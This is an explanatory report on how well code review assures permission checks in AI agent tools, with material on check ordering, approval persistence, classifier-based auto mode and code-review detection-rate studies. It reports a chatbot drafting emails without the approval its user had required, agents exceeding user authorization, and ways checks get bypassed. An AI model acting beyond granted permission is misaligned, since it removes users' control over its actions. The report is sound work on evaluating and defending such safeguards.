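# How much assurance code review gives for permission checks in AI agent tools

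## What permission checks do and what assurance means

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a file editor, an email account or a payment service. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with particular arguments, and a permission check is the code that decides whether to run the call, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. In code review, people or programs read code to find defects before release. If the agent does not run in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), the permission check is the last thing that can stop a model's mistake from taking effect. How much confidence a clean review justifies depends on what the check has to do and which claim about the code the review is meant to support.

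### The path of one tool call

A language model produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Some of that text is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The software around the model checks the request and runs the tool if the check allows the call. It then returns the result to the model as text, and the model may respond with another call.

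Products differ mostly in how they check calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the order of checks in its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. As of November 2026, a call passes through up to six steps. The software first runs any hooks, which are functions the developer has written to inspect calls. A hook can refuse a call, but a hook that returns "allow" does not exempt the call from the deny and ask rules that follow. Deny rules are patterns, and the software refuses any call that matches one, in every permission mode. If a call matches an ask rule, the software normally sends it for confirmation. Next, the software applies the permission mode, a general setting that can approve file edits, nearly everything, or nothing extra. Allow rules come after that, so if `npm test` is on the allowlist, the command runs at this point without anyone being asked. If no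 earlier step has settled the call, it goes to `canUseTool`, a function the developer writes that can decide by itself or show the call to a person.

Reviewers of such code need to know this order, because a check in `canUseTool` does not run for tools that an allow rule has already approved. Anthropic warns that such checks are "silently bypassed". The function itself may be correct, so a reviewer who reads only that function can miss the problem.

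### Authentication, authorization and approval

Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing means granting a principal access to something. A principal is the entity that holds the grants. The definitions of authenticating and authorizing come from the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary. Approval is narrower than either and means a person's consent to a tool call, given once or stored as a lasting rule.

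These distinctions are harder to apply to agents because an agent acts for somebody else. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions, and how to grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. These questions are still open. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments received and invited more ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI). Uchibeke (2026), whose company develops an authorization system for agents, observes in *Before the Tool Call* that existing identity standards establish who the agent is but not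 what it may do on each call.

Approval can fail even when authentication and authorization work. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) connected the Claude chatbot to a Gmail test account, signing in and granting access. They then set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the logged request was marked as not requiring approval. When they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

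An approval can also apply to later actions. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a user who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command creates a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, whereas approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends. The user may not have wanted a lasting rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, concludes that a repeated "yes" may reflect fatigue and that permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference.

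### Three requirements from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Courses still teach them. For example, Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduced the page that lists them for computer security students at the University of California, San Diego. Three of the eight matter most for permission checks.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means a check is missing if any path by which a tool can run skips it. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included paths outside normal operation, such as start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since that result must change whenever the authority does. A stored approval is one such remembered result. Michael and Roesner found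 that when a user reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the session kept its file permissions. They could find no way to withdraw those permissions other than using operating-system controls or uninstalling the app.

A designer should list the conditions under which access is allowed and refuse everything else by default, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a list of allowed conditions tends to block something that should have been allowed, and an annoyed user soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. Agent software often contains both defaults. The SDK's "dontAsk" mode refuses almost every call that would otherwise have prompted a person, while its "bypassPermissions" mode approves almost every call that no rule forbids. In "bypassPermissions" mode,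 a developer who has put only file reading on the allowlist has not confined the agent to reading files. A check that meets an error fails closed if it then refuses the call, and fails open if it allows the call.

The mechanism must also be small enough to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths, so errors that open them stay hidden until somebody reviews the software line by line, which works only if the design is small and simple.

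This advice has had a mixed reception. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Current agents do not obviously do better. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the decision order for one mode of Claude Code, and the first step alone has seven exceptions. Most of them make the check stricter, and each probably has a good reason, but a reader of the code has to keep them all in mind.

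### Checks made by code and checks made by a model

A check in ordinary code applies fixed instructions to the tool call: does the command match this pattern, is the amount below that limit? Uchibeke writes such a check as a function,

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L),

where T is the tool call, P a signed credential that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, Π the policy rules, D a decision to allow, deny or escalate, and L an entry in a log. The same inputs must always give the same decision. Every valid input must get one, an invalid credential or an unavailable policy must lead to "deny", and no tool may run unless D is "allow". The last condition is of a different sort from the others, because nothing inside the function can secure it. Uchibeke assumes that the surrounding agent software calls the function before each tool runs. Complete mediation therefore lies outside the function,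 in code that the reviewer has to find and read separately.

A check made by a language model sends the proposed call to a second model and acts on its verdict. Claude Code's "auto mode" works like this, with fixed rules applied before the model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model, a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a call. In figures from March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' real work. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. That is about nine cases, so the rate is a rough estimate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether something the user said amounted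 to consent.

People may well do worse than an automated check at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be a different size in real projects, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. It is easier to believe that people do worse, since users in general approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

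A model can therefore be the better permission check even though it is harder to assess through code review. A reviewer can read the code around the classifier and confirm that calls reach it and that a missing verdict leads to refusal, as Anthropic says it does, but can't tell from that code which calls the classifier will allow. Anthropic also says that the classifier respects limits users state in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish code, but that a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For a "hard guarantee", it recommends a deny rule.

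Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, proposed by researchers, that let users set permissions for agents. Twelve enforce those permissions deterministically, with fixed code. Three use a model as a guardrail, one of them only as an optional addition to fixed rules. Another three have a model write new enforcement code for each request, which Michael and Roesner do not count as deterministic. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. All five are closed-source, so the table records behaviour that they observed from outside.

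| Agent | Who or what decided, as Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Fixed settings for "Always allow" and "Blocked"; under "Needs approval", sometimes the user and sometimes a model |
| Claude Cowork | The user when prompted; otherwise the agent's own compliance |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, for every action that a permission policy covered |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody on the user's side: no permissions to set for its remote browser |
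| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | The user by default; a model if the user turned on automatic review |

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Later versions made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. For a growing number of users, a model now makes permission decisions that the survey found were mostly left to a person.

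### Assurance, and three claims a review might support

NIST, adapting an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or is expected to hold later. The stricter *System Assurance* entry in its glossary requires justified confidence that a system works as intended and is "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". Under either definition, the confidence must concern a particular claim and rest on evidence that someone else could examine. "The permission code passed review" does not specify such a claim, and people can interpret it as at least three different ones.

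The mildest claim is that the code is readable and sensible, meaning that the names are clear, the structure follows the design, and a colleague could maintain it. A competent reviewer can judge this directly, so a passed review is good evidence for it.

Someone might instead mean that the reviewer saw no defect. A passed review more or less guarantees this, but it is a fact about the reviewer. The detection rate, which is the share of the defects present that similar reviewers find in similar code, determines what it implies about the code.

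Users and operators care about the claim that no unauthorized call can run, and this report is about how much assurance code review gives for that claim. A specification is an exact statement of what the code must and must not do. The claim is that for every tool call *c* and every state *s* that the software can reach, *c* runs in *s* only if the specification permits it in that state. This includes calls no one has imagined and states no one has tested, and a single counterexample disproves the claim. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty of building secure systems to this "negative quality" of having to prevent all unauthorized actions.

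Even this claim is only as strong as its specification. Suppose the specification requires a person's approval for every shell command outside the allowlist. Code that always obtains the approval meets it, even if the person clicks "yes" without reading. Salerno and colleagues make the related point that what an agent may do differs from what its user intended, and that tools should keep the two separate. When a model decides whether a call may run, the specification that a code reviewer can check is even weaker: the call runs only if the classifier has returned "allow".

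Several methods can provide evidence for the claim. In code review, a reader compares the code with their understanding of what it should do, and can notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. Testing runs the software on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it gives direct evidence only about the calls somebody thought to try. Static analysis uses a program to search the source code for known defect patterns without running it. A formal proof is a machine-checked demonstration that the code, or a mathematical model of it, meets a stated specification for every input the specification covers. None of the 21 proposed systems in the survey had a formal proof for its enforcement code.

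## How many defects reviewers find

The detection rate of a code review is the number of defects it finds divided by the number present when it began. If reviewers find 60% of the defects in a certain kind of code, a change that contained five defects will have two left after review, on average. Software engineers have published detection rates since the 1970s, some of them above 80%. These figures need careful interpretation because nobody can count all the defects in real code.

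### Found, found later, never found

In the mid-1990s, Porter, Siy and colleagues ran an experiment on a live software project at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone switches, reported in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997). They wanted to know which way of organizing a review caught the largest share of defects, but they could not measure that share directly. They considered three substitutes. Defects found per thousand lines can be counted immediately, but this measure treats all code as equally faulty. The total number of defects can be estimated from how much reviewers' findings overlap, but this method broke down because the Lucent reviewers often found entirely different defects. Following the code through testing and use gives the most accurate count, but it comes too late to be useful, and it can still be hard to tell original defects from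 those introduced by later enhancements. The researchers settled for defects per thousand lines.

Most published rates rest on some version of the third substitute. Write F for the defects the review found, L for those that surfaced later, in testing or in use, and U for those that never surfaced. The detection rate is

F / (F + L + U),

but what people can calculate is F / (F + L). Leaving out U makes the figure too high, by an amount nobody knows. For permission checks U is probably large, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave: ordinary use seldom exposes a missing check.

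Researchers can plant defects in a program so that they know exactly how many there are to find. Knight and Myers had 14 graduate students inspect a C program of more than 4,000 lines, with 45 planted defects, in four phases. According to *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995), the students found 30 of the 45, or two thirds, in 66 person-hours. But Knight and Myers had chosen types of defect that the four phases ought to catch, and nobody knows how closely planted defects resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

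### Fagan's inspection

The best-known detection rates come from inspection, the older and more formal kind of review. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) described the five-step procedure he developed at IBM. A team inspected the design once it was complete, then the code as soon as it compiled cleanly. A good team had four people: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from another project.

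1. Overview: the author explains the background to the whole team. Code inspections can skip this step.
2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found.
3. Inspection: a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others raise errors, which the moderator records and classifies. Nobody looks for solutions, and the session ends within two hours because people find less after that.
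4. Rework: the author fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator confirms that every issue has a resolution. If the rework touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

For operating-system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He also defined "error detection efficiency" as the detection rate in percent.

His most quoted figure, 82%, comes from one COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, the programmers' own tests found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The 38 include errors from both the design and code inspections, so 82% is not the share found by reading code alone. The 82% also counts only errors that surfaced. If the program still held 10 undiscovered errors per thousand statements, inspections would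 have found 38 out of 56, or 68%.

Porter, Siy and Votta's review collected other industrial figures, including one from Fagan's later work and one Weller reported from the computer maker Bull HN. The denominators differ from row to row.

| Code | Share found | Counted against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna program, 4,439 statements | 82%, design and code inspections together | Errors known after testing and six months of use | Fagan |
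| One systems-programming case | About two thirds, design and code inspections together | Errors reported during development | Fagan |
| IBM program, 6,000 lines | 93% | Defects detected over the program's life | Porter and colleagues |
| Bull HN project | 70% | Defects detected by the end of system test | Porter and colleagues |
| C program with planted defects | 67% | The 45 planted defects | Porter and colleagues |

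About half of the errors the Aetna inspections found were logic errors, and in most of those the logic was missing rather than wrong. This is encouraging for permission checks, because it means a team that works from the design can notice when something is absent.

However, Porter, Siy and Votta concluded that the benefits of inspection "are often overstated", partly because the supporting studies were already 20 years old. They also cited studies in which almost half the defects found in testing were interface defects (faults in how parts of a program connect), and took this as a sign that inspections are poor at finding them. A permission check that works correctly, but that one tool's code never calls, is a similar fault.

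Rifkin and Deimel, whose work the same review describes, noticed that inspections at one organization had reduced the defects found in testing but had done little to reduce those that customers reported. They suspected that reviewers had learned how to run a meeting but not how to read a program. One of three development groups, each of 30 to 35 professionals, then had a day and a half of training in program comprehension. Customer-reported defects in that group's software fell by 90%, while the other groups saw no change. A single trained group is weak evidence for so large an effect, but the Lucent results are consistent with it.

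### Team size, meetings and reading speed

The Lucent experiment is unusually good evidence on how to organize a review, because it used professional developers, a real product and random assignment. Over 18 months, a pool of 11 experienced developers, with occasional help from six others, carried out 88 inspections of new C++ code for a compiler, typically in units of about 300 lines. The researchers randomly chose whether each team had one, two or four reviewers besides the code's author, and whether one or two teams inspected the unit. When there were two teams, they also randomized whether the author repaired the first team's findings before the second team started.

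Teams of two found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four. Single reviewers working in one session found fewer, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs did not improve results. Repairing defects between sessions did not reliably help either, and with two-person teams it doubled the typical wait for the final meeting, from about 10 working days to 20.

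Four reviewers did no better than two, which is odd because members of the same team rarely found the same defect. The median overlap in what they found while preparing was zero, so two extra readers should have added to the total. Larger teams threw out more of their members' findings at the meeting, which Porter and colleagues offer as a possible explanation, since some of those findings may have been real defects. The lack of overlap also suggests that many defects remained after each inspection, although overlap is unlikely anyway when a team finds only three or four defects in a unit.

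*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reanalysed the same 88 inspections to find what did explain the differences. The size of the unit, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers accounted for roughly twenty times as much of the variation as team size, number of sessions and repair policy combined. After allowing for these factors, team size had no significant effect. One of the two reviewers had never taken part in a single-reviewer, single-session inspection, which may partly explain why lone reviewers did badly. Who reads the code therefore probably matters more than how many people read it, so a record that "two reviewers approved" gives limited assurance if it doesn't identify them.

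Researchers disagree about how many defects are first found at review meetings. Reviewers at Lucent first noticed 30% of the defects at the meeting and the rest while preparing alone. Humphrey had put the meeting's share at about 25%, and Votta, who studied design inspections, at only about 5%. Design teams are larger and may prepare more thoroughly, which leaves fewer defects for the meeting to find. In an earlier experiment, graduate students inspecting requirements documents found about as many new defects at meetings as they lost by failing to record ones that individuals had already noticed.

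The evidence on reading speed is more consistent, though not entirely so. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and record the defects. Developers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in their code. Speed still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for developer ability. Because these developers were reviewing their own code, the rate may not apply exactly to reviewing a colleague's.

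An article on the software site CMCrossroads similarly recommends keeping reviews below 200 to 400 lines. It reports a review-tool vendor's own study, in which reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review went above 200 lines. The vendor had a commercial interest in the result, and the drop may also have occurred because large changes contain more routine code with fewer defects.

Reviewers may read slowly partly because they are finding defects. At Lucent, preparation time and defects found were weakly correlated (0.26), and Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model because a reviewer who keeps finding problems also takes longer. The Aetna inspection does not fit the rule. Its team read the code at 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting, several times faster than Fagan's rates for operating-system code, and still produced the 82% figure.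 The code was a business application, probably easier to follow than an operating system. Permission code, with its modes, exceptions and order of evaluation, seems closer to operating-system code.

### Review of small changes

Few teams now hold inspections. Instead, a developer usually proposes a change and one or more colleagues comment on it before it joins the main code, a practice researchers call modern code review. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, the proposal is called a pull request, and its page shows the altered lines and the discussion. Some projects require approval from a reviewer who knows the component, and others let authors merge their own work. There is normally no meeting, no reader and no prescribed preparation. According to *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, most large and successful open-source projects have adopted peer review, even though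 companies had struggled to adopt inspection.

The older experiments fit this practice fairly well. Reviewing small changes limits the amount of code read per sitting, and the Lucent results justify about one or two reviewers. But a team that skips the meeting loses the defects it would have added, somewhere between 5% and 30% of the defects found. The team also has no guarantee that someone goes through every branch, and a reviewer who sees only the altered lines may never open the file where a check is missing.

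Most issues that reviewers raise are not defects. Of the issues that the Lucent teams recorded at their meetings, 60% led only to changes in readability or coding style, 22% led to no change, and 18% were true defects, meaning violations of the requirements or design, or inefficiencies. Of the issues that individuals raised while preparing, only 13% were true defects. Lucent's reviewers were conducting formal inspections with the stated aim of finding defects, so informal review probably wouldn't produce a higher share.

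*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, draws on data from Microsoft. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, describes the title as a deliberate exaggeration and summarizes the paper's complaint as being that reviews are expensive and often find nothing serious enough to block a change. A review that finds nothing serious may have missed a defect or had none to find, so that finding is ambiguous. Reviews also have other uses, such as spreading knowledge of the code around a team, which can be good reasons for a company to keep them even if their detection rate is low, but these uses don't make an unauthorized tool call less likely.

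### Review coverage and later defects

Other studies look at how software fares after review. Thompson describes a study by McIntosh and colleagues of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Components with higher review coverage (the share of changes that receive any review) and participation (how much discussion they receive) tended to have fewer defects after release. Meneely and colleagues studied one release of Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is built, and found that files with vulnerabilities had had more reviewers. It is more likely that difficult and dangerous files attract more reviewers than that reviewers cause vulnerabilities.

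Thompson's own study, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, is much larger. It covers 2,881 GitHub projects with 354,548 pull requests and 464,280 issues (bug reports and requests filed by users and developers). There were too many issues to sort by hand, so Thompson trained a neural network to estimate what fraction of each project's issues were security bugs. A pull request counted as unreviewed if its own author merged it and nobody commented. The statistical model controlled for each project's size, age, popularity, number of contributors, number of pull requests, and whether its languages protect against memory errors.

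Ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 3.0% more issues and 1.7% more security bugs. One more line-by-line comment in the median pull request was associated with 9% fewer issues, but Thompson found no such link for security bugs. The effects are statistically significant but small. The median project had an estimated two security bugs, so 1.7% more is about 0.03 bugs. The security bug figures are also uncertain because a neural network estimated them. Its typical error was 1.4 percentage points in the range where most projects fall, and security bugs made up only about 5% of a project's issues on average.

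Even an exact correlation of this kind would not give a detection rate. If each change introduces *q* defects on average and review removes a share *p* of them, skipping review leaves about *p* × *q* extra defects per change. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed changes can at best estimate that product. For example, the extra is 0.01 both when reviewers catch half of the defects in code with 0.02 defects per change and when they catch a tenth in code with 0.1 per change. The first group of reviewers would deserve some trust with a permission check, while the second would deserve very little.

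These studies also measure reported problems rather than the defects present in the code. A popular project receives more reports because more people use it and more attackers examine it. In Thompson's data, a bare approval counts as a review even if the approver read nothing.

To get closer to cause and effect, Thompson looked for projects that had suddenly taken up review. Of these, 102 went from reviewing under a quarter of their changes to reviewing between half and three quarters, and 42 went above three quarters. Thompson compared them with 1,576 projects that never reviewed much. Moderate adoption seemed to help projects with many earlier security bugs. For a project with 50 of them, the model predicts 21 in the following period with review and 34 without. For a project with 10, however, it predicts 13 with review and 9 without. The two predictions cross at about 29 earlier bugs, and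 the average project had between 12 and 15, so for most projects moderate adoption went with more reported security bugs. The projects that went above three quarters showed no significant effect on reported security bugs.

Review could raise the count of reported bugs by making people look harder. Projects may also adopt review just as they gain users, who then report more bugs of every kind. Issues of all kinds in the moderate group rose from an average of 351 before the change to 445 after it, although the projects made fewer changes to their code. Thompson also suspected that the comparison projects were becoming less active, which would make review look worse than it is. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The hopeful interpretation, that review prevents many vulnerabilities in projects that already have a lot of them, is based on a small part of the sample.

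Evidence about defects in general may not apply to permission checks. Thompson cites a study by Camilo and colleagues that compared 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium with 374,686 ordinary bugs. It found that the files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities.

### When AI agents write the changes

All of these studies measured people reading their own or other people's code. The findings that depend on the reader should still hold when agents write the code and people review it, but an agent can produce code much faster than a person can read it. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes one person five hours to read. If a team's agents submit 1,000 lines a day and two people each read all of it at that pace, they spend ten hours a day between them on reading alone. The median inspection at Lucent took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including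 preparation, meetings and the author's time.

A team that cannot spare those hours has to read faster, read less or approve without reading. Kemerer and Paulk's results imply that faster reading lowers the detection rate. If the Lucent results are a guide, adding reviewers helps only up to a point, and it takes more hours. Large changes are also a risk in themselves. Thompson reports that Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that introduced them, and that those changes had added and removed more than twice as many lines as other changes.

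Coverage figures become less informative as well. Under Thompson's definition, a pull request is unreviewed only if its creator merges it without comment. If an agent opens the pull request and a person merges it unread, the change counts as reviewed because two parties took part. A team could therefore report complete coverage even if nobody had read the code. People with a long queue of pull requests may tire of reviewing them, as Salerno and colleagues suspect users tire of permission prompts.

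Findings that depend on the author are less likely to hold for agent-written code. Fagan's method relies on a coder who can explain the program aloud and who learns from each inspection which mistakes he tends to make. The person who submits an agent's change may know it no better than the reviewer does. Detection rates also depend on the kinds of defect present, and agents may make different mistakes from people, so a rate measured on human code is at best a rough guide to agent code, and the 82% figure would be a poor guide even without this difference.

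Careful reading can still be feasible where it matters most. At 200 lines an hour, two people can each read a 300-line permission module in an hour and a half, however much code the agents write elsewhere. This is a practical reason to keep the mechanism small, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. Reading the module works for defects inside it, but finding a missing check means reading every path that leads to a tool, and any change an agent submits may add another path.

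## Which security defects reviewers find and miss

A general detection rate is an average over many kinds of defect, and reviewers are much better at finding some kinds than others. In experiments, some researchers gave many people the same short program with known vulnerabilities and recorded who found them. Others searched the records of large projects for security defects that reviewers had caught or missed. Permission checks are part of access control, the rules and code that decide who may do what. None of the experiments described here tested an access-control defect, so all the figures for that category come from project records.

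### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) calls a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues the most relevant earlier work on the subject. Edmundson's team hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command from unchecked input. In cross-site scripting, a web page passes on unchecked input, which then runs as code in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a site acts on a request that a logged-in user never meant to send. None of the developers found all seven.

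More experienced developers were not reliably better at finding vulnerabilities. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may come from how readily they report a suspicion. Cross-site request forgery is the vulnerability type most like a permission failure in an agent, because the site has authenticated the user but has not confirmed that the user approves the action.

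The developers in that experiment knew they were looking for vulnerabilities. In ordinary review, nobody tells them whether there are any to find. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers recruited people online, describing the study only as research on code review. They analysed 146 valid responses, 105 of them from people with at least three years of professional experience.

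Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' holidays. The code contained one of two input-checking vulnerabilities, assigned at random. One was SQL injection, which has a pattern familiar from textbooks, and the other was a quantity accepted without a range check. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug to see whether participants were making an effort, and about half found it. Afterwards the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

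| Planted defect | Reviewers | Found before the warning | Found only after it | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

On the first reading, 52 people found the SQL injection and 28 missed it, while 14 found the unchecked quantity and 52 missed it. The odds of finding the SQL injection, which has a well-known pattern, were about seven times higher. The warning helped 20 more people, most of whom said they had needed a reminder to think about security. It did not help the other 60. Some lacked the knowledge, and eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

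Participants who usually consider vulnerabilities when they write code did better on the first reading, as did those who review code often. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. For permission code, the 21% is probably a better guide than the 65%, because a check that enforces a spending limit depends on the same kind of range checking, and many permission mistakes involve product-specific rules that textbooks don't describe.

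A real team doesn't know whether a change contains a vulnerability, so it can't warn its reviewers of one, but it can ask them to look. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of asking, with 150 participants who reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hash function (a way of scrambling data that is hard to reverse) that attackers can now defeat.

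The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no instruction about security. The researchers asked the other three to look for security problems, and gave one of those groups a general checklist and another a tailored one. The general checklist had 22 questions, cut down from a 78-item list published by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The tailored checklist had seven questions, all relevant to the code under review.

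| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The researchers report that the request made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Each person had two vulnerabilities to find. The 33 people without the request found eight of a possible 66 (12%), and the 117 people with it found 127 of a possible 234 (54%). The share found rose about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for an instruction of a few lines.

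Neither checklist significantly improved on the request alone. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the hash function result (68% against 61%) is compatible with one. Still, it is surprising that the tailored list did not help more, because it came close to pointing at the defects. Part of the explanation is that several participants said they did not know MD5 was weak. A question about hash functions is of little use to someone who believes the one in the code is fine.

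Even after the request, more than half of the participants missed the password in the log, although the platform displayed all the code on one page. Participants were more likely to find it if they spent longer on the review and less likely if they reported longer interruptions, which fits the evidence on reading speed.

Most reviewers at work are probably like the group that was told nothing about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. A team that wants to know whether an unauthorized tool call can run should therefore ask that in the review request. Otherwise, the team can't tell from an approval whether the reviewer considered it.

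### Security defects on real projects

Reviewers seldom raise security concerns. Di Biase and colleagues read three random samples of 385 review comments written on Chromium in 2014. Eleven of the 1,155 comments, about 1%, raised a security concern. Bosu, Carver and colleagues (*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, 2014) identified 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects, about one in 650. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, 2021) examined 404,878 reviews from Chromium OS, the operating system built around the Chromium browser, and found 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect, about one in 785.

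Both of the larger studies began by searching comments for security-related keywords, so they missed comments that described a vulnerability without using those keywords. Even complete counts would not give detection rates, because nobody knows how many of the changes were vulnerable.

Bosu and colleagues also found that experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes because they wrote more code, but a change by a less experienced contributor was between 1.8 and 24 times more likely to be vulnerable. Larger changes were riskier, and modified files were more likely to contain vulnerabilities than new ones. The search for vulnerabilities started from reviewers' comments, so part of the difference by experience may come from reviewers looking harder at newcomers' work.

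To learn what reviewers miss, Paul and colleagues compared reviews that had caught a security defect with reviews that had let one through, a case-control design borrowed from medicine. To find the successful reviews, two of the researchers read the 7,572 comments from the keyword search and kept the 516 reviews in which a reviewer had identified a real defect and the author had accepted the point or fixed the code.

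To find the unsuccessful reviews, they started from security bugs that the project had already fixed, 239 of which they could use. They traced each bug's repaired lines back through the code's history to the change that introduced the bug, then found the review that approved that change. This gave 374 reviews, because some bugs came from several changes. They then sorted all the defects by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software faults.

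| Type of defect in Chromium OS | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Resource not properly released | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition (the result depends on timing) | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Error at the edge of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Resource exposed to the wrong party | 15 | 35 |
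| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Data accepted without verifying its origin | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A call to a dangerous function is visible on a single line, and reviewers can check a buffer calculation by reading a few lines around it. They may have to run the program or know how distant parts of it fit together to notice an invalid input or a faulty authorization. The Braz experiments offer some support, since participants found the weak hash function, which appeared by name in the code, more often than the password logged through an error message.

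The Chromium browser's records fit this explanation less well. Di Biase and colleagues compared 71 security defects that reviewers caught with 114 that they missed, which were traced from public vulnerability reports. Reviewers missed 12 of 27 cross-site scripting defects in the browser's own code, 33 of 41 defects in a group that covers misuse of C++, and 18 of 24 buffer errors. Di Biase and colleagues had expected reviewers to do better on these because the faults are localized.

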